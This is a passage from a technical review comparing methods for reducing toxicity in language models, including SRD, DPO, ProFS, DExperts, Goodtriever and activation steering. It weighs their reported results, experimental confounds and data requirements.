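| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

SRD had the lowest ratio for every model. It removed 76% of the toxic outputs from Llama-3.2-3B and 63% of those from Qwen, but only 49% and 44% of those from the two larger Llama models. After training, one in five outputs from Llama-3.1-8B was still toxic.

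The worst outputs hardly improved. The highest toxicity score was above 0.90 for every model and training set, and the lowest SRD reached was 0.902, down from 0.944. The mean of the 50 highest scores fell more, from 0.864 to 0.666 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.900 to 0.785 for Llama-3.1-8B. SRD makes toxic text less frequent but doesn't limit how toxic the remaining text can be.

### Unequal conditions

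SRD had two advantages in this comparison besides the quality of its pairs. The more obvious one is that its training prompts came from ToxiGen, the same source as the test prompts, while the other two collections came from elsewhere. Many of ToxiGen's statements resemble one another, so training on some of them probably helps with the rest.

SRD's pairs also came from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues recommend such pairs because DPO works best when the reference model could plausibly have written both texts. For pairs from another source, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred texts. Zhang and colleagues used the original model as the reference, so the texts in ParaDetox and DetoxLLM were probably less typical of it than SRD's. Using the model's own texts is a real benefit of SRD, unlike the shared source of the prompts.

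The training settings also differed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times lower for ParaDetox than for SRD on three of the four models, so ParaDetox may have performed poorly because the models learned too little from it. On the fourth, Llama-3-8B, SRD had a slightly lower rate than either rival but still reached 21.5%, against 30.1% for ParaDetox and 28.0% for DetoxLLM. It also used only 9,230 pairs, compared with ParaDetox's 15,000. The learning rate can't explain SRD's lead on this model, but the shared source of the prompts still might.

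### Prompts from ParaDetox

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 4,000 ParaDetox prompts. One was the model they had trained on pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. They trained another on the results of running the SRD loop on 6,000 ParaDetox sentences.

The remaining tuned version used COUNT, a method Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023) designed for rewriting toxic text. COUNT trains a model to produce the polite version of a sentence and penalises it for reproducing the toxic original, to keep a gap between the probabilities of the two. It needs existing pairs of toxic and polite sentences, which here came from ParaDetox's human rewrites. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt COUNT because the original used a different kind of model, so their results may understate how well it works.

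| Version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Toxic ratio | Mean of 50 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 9.16% | 0.792 |
| SRD, trained on ToxiGen prompts | 7.30% | 0.694 |
| COUNT | 6.63% | 0.739 |
| SRD, trained on ParaDetox prompts | 6.38% | 0.693 |

The ToxiGen-trained model cut toxic outputs by 76% on ToxiGen prompts but by only 20% on the prompts in the second row. The smaller reduction is probably not due to chance, since it amounts to about 74 fewer toxic outputs in 4,000, but most of the benefit is lost. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this row that SRD generalises strongly, which overstates the result.

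Transfer in the other direction looks better. Training the same model on ParaDetox's human pairs reduced its toxic ratio on ToxiGen prompts by 52%, from 33.7% to 16.3%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that training on human rewrites generalizes better, but it does give reason to doubt that SRD's lead on ToxiGen would hold everywhere.

Even with matching prompts, SRD reduced the ratio by only 30% on ParaDetox, so the source of the training prompts can't fully explain the drop in performance. SRD's lead over COUNT is about ten outputs in 4,000, which could easily be chance. SRD seems to have done about as well as COUNT without needing human rewrites, which would be useful to anyone who has toxic prompts but can't afford crowdworkers.

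### SRD against CMD

CMD, a 2024 method by Tang and colleagues, also creates its own pairs. A small neural network finds and masks the toxic parts of a text, and a language model then fills in the gaps. CMD relies heavily on Perspective to decide what is toxic.

Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same 6,000 prompts, trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set of pairs and used a common test set:

| Training pairs | Toxic ratio | Highest score | Mean of 50 highest scores | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
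|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 0.960 | 0.843 | 5.38 | 35.3% |
| CMD | 14.4% | 0.902 | 0.738 | 5.28 | 36.8% |
| SRD | 11.4% | 0.911 | 0.708 | 5.22 | 38.0% |

This is a better comparison of methods than the one with ParaDetox and DetoxLLM, because neither method's prompts were closer to the test than the other's. CMD may even have had an advantage, since Perspective helped build its pairs and also scored the final outputs. SRD still reduced the toxic ratio by 57%, compared with 46% for CMD. The result covers only one small model. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many pairs CMD produced from the prompts, so SRD may have benefited from more data as well as better rewrites.

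### General abilities after training

SRD did no obvious harm to the models' performance on standard tests. On MMLU, accuracy changed as follows after training on pairs from 20,000 prompts:

| Model | Untreated | Tuned on SRD pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.5% | 63.2% |

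On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86% to 85% and Qwen's rose from 85% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the other two models.

They attribute the stable MMLU results to self-generated data, which adds no outside information that could interfere with what a model knows. This may explain why accuracy didn't fall, but polite rewrites are very unlikely to have taught Llama-3.2-3B more history or physics. Perhaps training made the models better at giving answers in the expected format. Qwen's starting score of 60.5% is consistent with this, because Rodríguez and colleagues measured 74.3% for a Qwen model of the same size.

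Training also raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at detecting hate in 10,000 tweets from ImplicitHate from 75.7% to 84.0%, and its AUC from 0.689 to 0.709. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to toxic content. But if AUC is again 1 minus the average of the two error rates, the model must have become at least four percentage points worse at recognising whichever class was rarer in the test, because accuracy rose so much more than AUC. If hateful tweets were rarer, the tuned model missed more of them than before.

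### The rise in perplexity

Perplexity changed more than the test scores:

| Model | Untreated | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.85 | 4.57 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.77 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.43 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.11 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 4.82 |

Zhang and colleagues consider an average below 5 a sign of high quality. However, SRD more than doubled the starting value for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen.

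The starting perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.85, is suspiciously low. It corresponds to an average token probability of 54%, which is very high for varied text sampled at a temperature of 1. Repetition could explain it. For example, if a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of one sixth each, then repeats the passage twice with a probability of 0.97 per token, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.85.

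ToxiGen prompts often list several similar statements, which encourages this kind of repetition. In one published output, untreated Llama-3.1-8B repeats the same insult about Native Americans in a string of statements. If such outputs were common, the rise to 4.44 and part of the fall in toxicity might both have occurred because the tuned model stopped repeating itself. A count of distinct word sequences could test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't provide one. They also don't name the model that evaluated the text.

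Some evidence supports a less favourable explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on a different set of toxic and non-toxic pairs. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 7 to 15. Repetitive answers to hateful prompts can't explain that increase, so DPO itself may have made the model worse at ordinary text. However, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text barely changed. SRD's perplexities alone can't show whether its output became more varied or simply worse.

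### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO to find out how the training reduced toxicity. They created 24,576 pairs, which Uppaal and colleagues later drew on for ProFS. They stopped training after about 6,000 pairs, when continuing no longer helped. On the 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Given the prompt "Holy", the original model continued with a swearword, while the tuned model wrote "cow, this is a great book!"

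Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains attention heads and 4,096 neurons. A neuron compares the current activations with its input weights to compute how strongly it responds. It then multiplies its output vector by this number and adds the result to the activations. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors make swearwords or insults more likely.

DPO barely changed the model's weights, even those of the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that these neurons responded less. The model kept the ability to write abuse but learned to bypass it.

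For example, if a neuron has input weights (1, −1) and the activations are (3, 1), its response is 3 − 1 = 2. If earlier layers shift the activations to (2.1, 1.9), the response falls to 0.2, although the neuron is unchanged. Multiplying its input weights by 10 brings the response back to 2.

Lee and colleagues did much the same to the real model. They took seven toxic neurons, out of more than 98,000 neurons, and multiplied their input weights by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity didn't get worse.

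Yang and colleagues accept that DPO makes only small changes to the weights, but dispute that quieter toxic neurons explain most of its effect. They took untreated models and set the responses of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average values these neurons had after DPO. If Lee and colleagues were right, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. The actual shares were much lower:

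| Model | Toxicity score, untreated | Toxicity score, DPO | Share of DPO's reduction from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect was spread across the network. DPO slightly weakened many neurons that push towards toxic text and strengthened many that push away from it. Just over half of all neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the others partly offset that reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes into the untreated models, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in the other two.

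This is strong evidence against the simpler explanation, especially for the newer models. It is also compatible with the seven-neuron experiment, because amplifying a few toxic neurons can restore abusive output even if DPO mainly worked through thousands of others. Uppaal and colleagues likewise found that DPO's effect on GPT-2 builds up gradually, with each of the upper layers adding to it.

Yang and colleagues then used the finding to reduce toxicity at inference time by changing the responses of about half of a model's neurons by 1%. The method needs a toxic direction in the activations to decide which way to change each neuron. One version used no training pairs and derived the direction from only ten words, by subtracting the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from that of five swearwords. When this version changed 60% of the neurons, Llama-3.1-8B's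 toxicity score fell to 0.258, close to DPO's 0.241. The model's output overlapped slightly less with real Wikipedia text than it did with DPO.

Neither research group studied a model trained on SRD's pairs. But SRD uses the same loss, so its tuned models probably also keep most of their ability to write toxic text. If a developer releases such a model's weights, others could probably restore the old behaviour with a small edit or a little further training.

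## How the effect changes with the length of the signal list

SRD can rewrite a toxic sentence only if a listed word triggers a check, so the length of the list affects how many pairs it collects. To find a good length, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with each of their four models on 6,000 ToxiGen prompts, using lists of 5, 10, 50 and 100 words. They then fine-tuned the model on the pairs from each run.

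The number of pairs indicates how often the loop rewrote text during generation. But the toxicity scores come from the tuned models, so they don't measure how toxic the loop's own output would be with a longer list.

Zhang and colleagues present the toxicity scores as curves. Both the toxic ratio and the mean of the 50 highest scores generally fall as the list gets longer. The comparison with CMD gives exact figures for one run, in which Llama-3.2-3B's toxic ratio fell to 11.4%. (It doesn't state the list length, but the perplexity of 5.22 matches the 50-word run.)

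They judge 50 words to be the best balance between detoxification and the amount of computation. They don't report how long the loop took with each list, so it's hard to check the computation side of that judgement.

### Pairs collected with each list

| Model | 5 words | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | Gain from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,383 | 2,379 | 7,520 | 11,423 | 52% |
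| Llama-3-8B | 1,921 | 2,218 | 3,672 | 4,390 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 514 | 2,426 | 4,621 | 4,919 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,090 | 1,268 | 2,346 | 2,503 | 7% |

As the signal list grew from 5 to 100 words, the number of pairs rose more than eightfold for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.3-fold for Qwen. The last 50 words added very little for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen, so 50 seems a sensible length. That choice is less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, because its number of pairs was still rising substantially at 100 words.

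### A simple model of coverage

Some flattening is to be expected, because the list starts with the most frequent words. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 words can signal toxicity and that their frequencies follow this law exactly. A list of the top $k$ words then covers this share of all their occurrences:

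$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{1000} 1/r}$$

A five-word list covers 2.28/7.49, or about 31%, and lists of 10, 50 and 100 words cover about 39%, 60% and 69%. On average, each of the first five words adds about 6 percentage points, while each of the last 50 adds less than 0.2.

To compare this with SRD, we give each result in the next table as a share of the result for 100 words. The first row shows occurrences covered in the illustration, and the other rows show pairs collected.

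| | 5 words | 10 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 44% | 56% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 21% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 51% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 49% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 51% | 94% |

The illustration fits Llama-3-8B and Qwen surprisingly well. This must be partly luck, because the illustration counts occurrences of words, while the loop counts rewrites. If a sentence contains two listed words and the first leads to a rewrite, the second doesn't add to the number of rewrites.

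For Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the shortest list did far worse than the illustration predicts. One possible reason is that their lists lack the word "not", which is among the top five only for Llama-3-8B and Qwen. The check covers the whole text so far, so a check at a very common word can detect an insult that appeared several words earlier. If "not" was between sixth and tenth on Llama-3.2-3B's list, that would also help explain why its pairs rose almost fivefold when the list grew from five words to ten. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues publish only the lists of five.

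In *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, Lu and Lam (2024) used a public list of 254 toxic words, which Llama's tokenizer splits into 404 tokens. They banned a quarter, half, three quarters and all of these tokens in NSFW-3B, a model trained to write obscenities. On harmless conversation prompts, GPT-4's toxicity rating of the output fell from 0.89 with no tokens banned to 0.66, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.13 respectively. The full list covered 72% of the toxic words the model generated.

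This test involved no retraining, so the list alone caused the drop. The effect didn't flatten until the last quarter, which would make sense if Lu and Lam didn't ban the most frequent tokens first. But they told GPT-4 to treat swearwords as toxic even when used harmlessly, so a ban on swearwords was bound to score well. The figures are also weak evidence about ToxiGen's polite stereotypes.

### Why longer lists cause more false alarms

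Words further down a signal list are likely to be less specific to toxic text. Because SRD counts every word in a marked expression, a long list can include more words such as "capable" and "being", which often appear in harmless sentences.

Suppose a collection of sentences contains "stupid" 100 times, 70 of them in toxic sentences. It also has 400 sentences that contain "being" but no other listed word, and 20 of these are toxic. Adding "being" to the list lets the model catch up to 20 more toxic sentences but also causes 380 needless checks.

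Most of these checks should return "No" and only use some computation. But if the model classifies sentences as accurately as Llama-3.2-3B did on labelled ToxiGen statements, it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 toxic sentences and wrongly flag 18 of the 380 harmless ones. Half of the new pairs would then train the model to avoid harmless text. With Llama-3.1-8B's lower error rates, the loop would collect 20 correct pairs and 4 wrong ones. Both models would probably make more mistakes on the loop's unfinished text than on the ToxiGen statements.

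The pair counts suggest that something like this may have happened. At Llama-3.1-8B's untreated toxic ratio of 39.5%, 6,000 prompts would produce about 2,400 toxic outputs. The 100-word list led to 11,423 rewrites, nearly five times as many. The model continues writing after each rewrite, so one output can lead to several, which may explain much of the excess. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the original sentences scored above 0.5 with each list, a figure that would help show how many were false alarms.

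### List length, pair numbers and learning rates

The toxicity curves don't isolate the effect of list length. A longer list produced more pairs in every case, so a model trained with the 100-word list also had more training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of short lists to smaller data sets.

They also changed the learning rate from run to run. The table gives it in millionths:

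| Model | 5 words | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 (two passes) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 5 | 3 (two passes) | 7 |

The 5-word runs all had the lowest rate. For Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the rate was ten times as high in the 10-word runs as in the 5-word runs. Two runs also went through their pairs twice instead of once.

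The batch size was 1, so each pair presumably led to one weight update. The number of updates times the learning rate is a crude measure of how much a model could change in training. With 10 words instead of 5, this product was 47 times as large for Llama-3.2-3B, 17 times as large for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 6 times as large for Llama-3-8B and Qwen. A big drop in toxicity between 5 and 10 words could therefore come mostly from stronger training.

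Learning rates can matter this much. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and DPO's penalty strength $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they estimated that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. The worst combinations made the model score lower than it had before DPO. These scores measure the quality of chat answers, and toxicity may respond differently.

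A low rate probably makes the five-word lists look worse than they are. When *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) used DPO to train a model to improve molecules, lower rates led to smaller edits and smaller gains. The rate made little difference in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which trained a model to recognise paraphrases. But that experiment used 283,000 examples, so small changes could add up to a large one even at a low rate. With 514 pairs, there is much less opportunity for this.

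Zhang and colleagues say that data sets of different sizes required different settings. This is plausible because Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for one data set don't reliably carry over to another, so using the same rate for every list would not guarantee a fair test. Ideally, Zhang and colleagues would have tuned each run with the same care, but they don't describe how they chose the rates.

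A better experiment would draw 500 pairs at random from each list's output, since the smallest set has 514. The researchers would try the same range of learning rates on each set and repeat the training with several random samples. Any remaining difference would come from the kind of pairs each list collects. To measure the list's effect during generation, they would also need to score the loop's complete output for each list, without fine-tuning.

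Some of SRD's existing runs come close to the first of these tests. For Llama-3-8B, the five-word list collected 1,921 pairs from 6,000 prompts, and the 50-word list collected 1,928 from 3,000 prompts. Both runs used one pass and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 10-word list collected 2,426 pairs and the 50-word list 2,430, both with one pass and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In each case, the longer list's pairs came from half as many prompts, so they may be less varied. Still, comparing the toxicity of these tuned models would be more informative than the published curves. Zhang and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they plot the two kinds of run in separate graphs.

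### Perplexity by list length

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuned models write high-quality text whatever the length of the list. These are the perplexities:

| Model | Untreated | 5 words | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.85 | 4.43 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.77 | 2.81 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.38 | 5.27 | 5.07 | 5.22 | 5.06 |
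| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.11 | 3.75 | 3.77 | 5.16 | 6.05 |

The conclusion holds for Llama-3.2-3B, whose perplexity stayed slightly below its starting value. It is doubtful for Qwen, whose perplexity almost tripled with 100 words. With both 50 and 100 words, Qwen's perplexity exceeded 5, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use for quality. The length of the list may not be the cause, because Qwen's learning rate also more than doubled between those two runs. In the matched runs on Llama-3-8B, perplexity was nearly the same with 5 words (2.81) as with 50 (2.85).

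Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity jumped to 4.43 with the five-word list and hardly changed with longer lists, even though the product of updates and learning rate was about 17 times as large in the 100-word run. This pattern fits better with the untreated model often repeating itself, and a little training being enough to stop it, than with DPO steadily damaging the model's text. Steady damage should have kept raising perplexity.

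## How the effect changes with the amount of contrastive data

A longer signal list or a larger set of prompts can yield more pairs for SRD. The question of how much data is enough applies to every method that learns from toxic and non-toxic text, and published tests have used anywhere from five pairs to millions of tokens.

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because researchers count different things. DExperts and Goodtriever both use Jigsaw comments, and researchers count tokens for both, but a comment averaged about 63 tokens for DExperts and 36 for Goodtriever. Researchers count pairs for ProFS and DPO, sentences in each of two unmatched sets for LinEAS, and prompts for SRD, where each prompt can produce several pairs or none.

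### Small training sets for DExperts

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with their own definition of harmful language could build an anti-expert from a small amount of data. They trained experts and anti-experts on 40,960, 204,800, 1.024 million, 5.12 million and 10.24 million tokens, then used each pair to steer GPT-2 Large on 1,000 prompts.

The smallest set used to tune DExperts had about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic collection, and tuning on it took about three minutes on one GPU. This lowered EMT from 0.527 to about the level of GeDi, which scored 0.363 in the main test. DExperts scored 0.314 in that test with the full collection, so 650 comments seem to give about three quarters of the full collection's reduction in EMT. EMT continued to fall as the sets grew.

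More data also meant more training, because each model went through its set exactly once. Liu and colleagues tested the models after every fifth of a pass, but this doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. After a fifth of the 204,800-token set, a model has seen 40,960 tokens, as many as the smallest set contains. Several passes over 650 comments might have worked better than one, or the anti-expert might have started to memorise them.

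### Goodtriever's two stores

Pozzobon and colleagues varied the toxic and non-toxic stores separately, testing six sizes of each. EMT stayed between 0.19 and 0.26 in all 36 combinations, compared with 0.39 for untreated GPT-2 Large. Six of these combinations appear below, with store sizes in tokens. Diversity is the number of different words relative to text length, and was 0.58 for the untreated model.

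| Toxic store | Non-toxic store | EMT | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.23 | 19 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 40 million | 0.24 | 15 | 0.43 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.22 | 44 | 0.58 |
| 500,000 | 40 million | 0.24 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 10 million | 500,000 | 0.22 | 98 | 0.59 |
| 10 million | 40 million | 0.22 | 29 | 0.59 |

A toxic store of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 280 comments, reduced EMT nearly as much as one of 10 million tokens, but the text became repetitive. Pozzobon and colleagues consider diversity unacceptable when the store has fewer than 500,000 tokens, or about 14,000 comments.

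The number of neighbours may explain the repetition. Goodtriever retrieves the 1,024 nearest entries for each token, which is about 10% of a store of 10,000 entries but only 0.01% of a store of 10 million. In the smaller store, many of these entries have little to do with the current text, so the penalties vary less with context and work more like vocabulary shifting.

Low perplexity is misleading here because repetitive text is easy to predict. With 10,000 toxic tokens and 40 million non-toxic ones, perplexity was 15, compared with 24.7 for the untreated model. Choosing a store by EMT and perplexity alone would have meant picking one of the worst in the grid.

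Perplexity was highest with the opposite imbalance, 10 million toxic tokens and only 500,000 non-toxic ones. The non-toxic store probably had too few close matches to cancel the ordinary words that the toxic comments also contain.

Larger stores made almost no difference to toxicity when Pozzobon and colleagues tested two sizes on the 13-billion-parameter mGPT in their multilingual follow-up. EMT was 0.30 with 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic comments, and about 0.29 with 10,000 toxic and 20,000 non-toxic comments. The untreated model's EMT was 0.46.

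They also varied the stores for Portuguese alone and report that adding non-toxic tokens significantly reduced toxicity, which they describe as similar to the English result. In the English grid, however, EMT barely changed with the size of the non-toxic store. With 500,000 toxic tokens, EMT rose from 0.22 to 0.24 as the non-toxic store grew eightyfold.

### ProFS and DPO with the same pairs

The clearest test of data size compares ProFS, which edits the model's weights, with DPO, which fine-tunes the model, on the same kind of data. Uppaal and colleagues applied both to GPT-2 Medium with between 5 and 1,000 pairs, and repeated each test three times with different random pairs. The table gives the average toxicity score on the challenging prompts, with the standard deviation across the runs in brackets. The untreated model scored 48.0%.

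| Pairs | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9% (4.2) | 40.7% (4.1) |
| 10 | 47.7% (4.1) | 42.6% (6.8) |
| 20 | 47.5% (4.0) | 38.7% (4.7) |
| 50 | 47.4% (3.3) | 30.6% (3.5) |
| 100 | 46.1% (2.7) | 28.6% (3.3) |
| 500 | 37.6% (1.0) | 26.8% (0.9) |
| 1,000 | 37.6% (0.5) | 26.6% (0.7) |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved about 81% of the toxicity reduction it achieved with 1,000. With 5 to 20 pairs, it still helped on average, but the result depended heavily on which pairs Uppaal and colleagues drew. Going from 5 pairs to 10 raised the average toxicity score, presumably by chance.

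DPO barely reduced toxicity with 50 pairs, and with 1,000 it still reduced toxicity less than ProFS did with 50. This may be partly because Uppaal and colleagues ended each run when the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving, and by then a small data set may not have changed the model much. However, DPO left perplexity at about 29.8 at every data set size, while ProFS raised it from 29.7 to between 31.2 and 32.5.

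The smallest figures for ProFS slightly understate how much data the method needs, because the developer also has to choose how many directions to remove, and a wrong choice can damage the model. Uppaal and colleagues used 50 pairs to make a first estimate, usually two or three directions per layer, and then settled the number by further testing. A developer with only five pairs couldn't follow this procedure.

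They also checked whether different samples lead to the same toxic subspace. The subspace from 50 pairs overlapped strongly with one from 500, while a random matrix had almost no overlap.

### Activation steering with 32 or 1,024 sentences

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated their comparison of steering methods with 1,024 sentences in each set instead of 32. The table shows the share of toxic outputs on TET, the harder of their two prompt sets, with results for the 32-sentence sets first. The last column shows the reinforcement-learning method they used for comparison, which trains on the same classifier used in the test.

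| Model | Untreated | LinEAS | Lin-AcT | ITI | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 12.7% → 12.6% | 13.9% → 11.6% | 18.2% → 15.5% | 7.9% → 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4% | 4.0% → 3.5% | 7.8% → 6.1% | 7.2% → 2.7% | 3.5% → 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% | 12.1% → 9.5% | 11.1% → 9.4% | 15.2% → 10.7% | 5.1% → 2.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2% | 15.4% → 13.9% | 16.0% → 13.6% | 20.7% → 18.2% | 6.6% → 5.3% |

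All of these methods improved with more data, but LinEAS gained little from 32 times as much. For Qwen-1.5B, the gain from the extra data on TET was smaller than the variation between runs. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic outputs with LinEAS fell in three models and rose from 0.73% to 0.95% in Gemma. Rodríguez and colleagues also trained LinEAS for ten times as many steps on the larger sets, so the extra sentences may not account for all of the improvement.

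With the larger sets of contrastive data, ITI did better than LinEAS on TET for Gemma, and Lin-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS for the other three models. These results come from the LinEAS paper and contradict its claim that LinEAS is well ahead of the other methods in this setting. LinEAS is more attractive when examples are scarce.

CAA, again applied at every layer with a fixed strength, responded quite differently:

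| Model | Toxic outputs on TET, 32 → 1,024 | MMLU accuracy, untreated | MMLU accuracy, 32 → 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.0% | 37.7% → 53.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4% → 3.2% | 53.0% | 26.9% → 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.3% → 0.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% → 23.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 9.3% → 11.2% | 74.3% | 48.6% → 68.6% |

The extra contrastive sentences did not reduce toxicity in three of the four models, but they reversed most of the damage to general knowledge. DeepSeek-7B remained broken with both amounts of data, so its problem was probably the strength of the steering rather than a lack of data.

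### Why a steering vector needs few examples

A simple model of sampling error accounts for much of this. Suppose the true difference between non-toxic and toxic activations is a vector of length $s$. The difference within any one pair is that vector plus noise from sources such as topic and sentence length. Let $V$ be the variance of the noise, summed over all the activations. Averaging $n$ independent pairs leaves the true vector unchanged and reduces the squared length of the noise to about $V/n$.

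In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to any given direction. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimated vector is then about $s^2 + V/n$, and the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+V/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/n}}, \qquad r = \frac{V}{s^2}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the direction is exactly right, and 0 means that it is useless. These values are an illustration, with two invented values of $r$:

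| Examples | Cosine for r = 10 | Cosine for r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With $r = 100$, the noise in a single pair is about ten times as long as the signal, yet 500 pairs give a cosine of 0.91. Another 4,500 pairs would raise the cosine by only 0.08. If the noise variance is ten times as high, a developer needs ten times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

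The ProFS results fit this model loosely. If ProFS removes a single estimated toxic direction, the share of the toxic component removed is the square of the cosine between the estimated and true directions. With $r = 10$, that share is 33% for 5 pairs, 83% for 50 and 91% for 100. The measured reductions in toxicity were 34%, 81% and 91% of the reduction with 1,000 pairs. This close match is partly luck, because the results for 10 and 20 pairs are well below the model's predictions and toxicity needn't fall in proportion to the share removed.

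Uppaal and colleagues derive a related limit for ProFS. In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and purely random noise, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{D}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the number of activations per token. For GPT-2 Medium, $D$ is 1,024. Going from 50 pairs to 500 lowers the limit by 56%, and doubling again to 1,000 lowers it by only another 17%. The first term doesn't shrink however many pairs a developer adds.

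Sampling error is also a plausible explanation for CAA's odd behaviour, though nobody has measured $r$ for these models. Noise makes the estimated vector longer as well as less accurate. With $r = 100$, the vector from 32 examples is about twice its proper length, while the one from 1,024 is only 5% too long. On average, the part that points away from toxicity is the same in both cases. The rest pushes the activations in other directions, which harms MMLU accuracy. Extra examples therefore reduce this harm without strengthening the part that reduces toxicity.

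The same calculation applies to unmatched sets, with a separate term for each. If the toxic texts have variance $V_1$ and the non-toxic texts $V_2$, the squared noise is $V_1/n + V_2/m$ for $n$ toxic and $m$ non-toxic examples. If both variances are 50 and the signal has length 1, the cosine is 0.58 with 50 texts in each set. Increasing only the non-toxic set to 5,000 raises it to 0.71, but 500 texts in each set gives 0.91 with about a fifth as many texts in total. Clean text is easy to find, so a developer may collect far more of it than is useful.

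Independence between examples matters because averaging doesn't remove noise they share. A thousand comments from one argument about football, for instance, all share a topic.

### Wrong labels

Judgements of toxicity differ, so any large collection contains mistakes. To measure their effect, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and the non-toxic text in a growing share of 500 pairs:

| Pairs swapped | DPO | ProFS |
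|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

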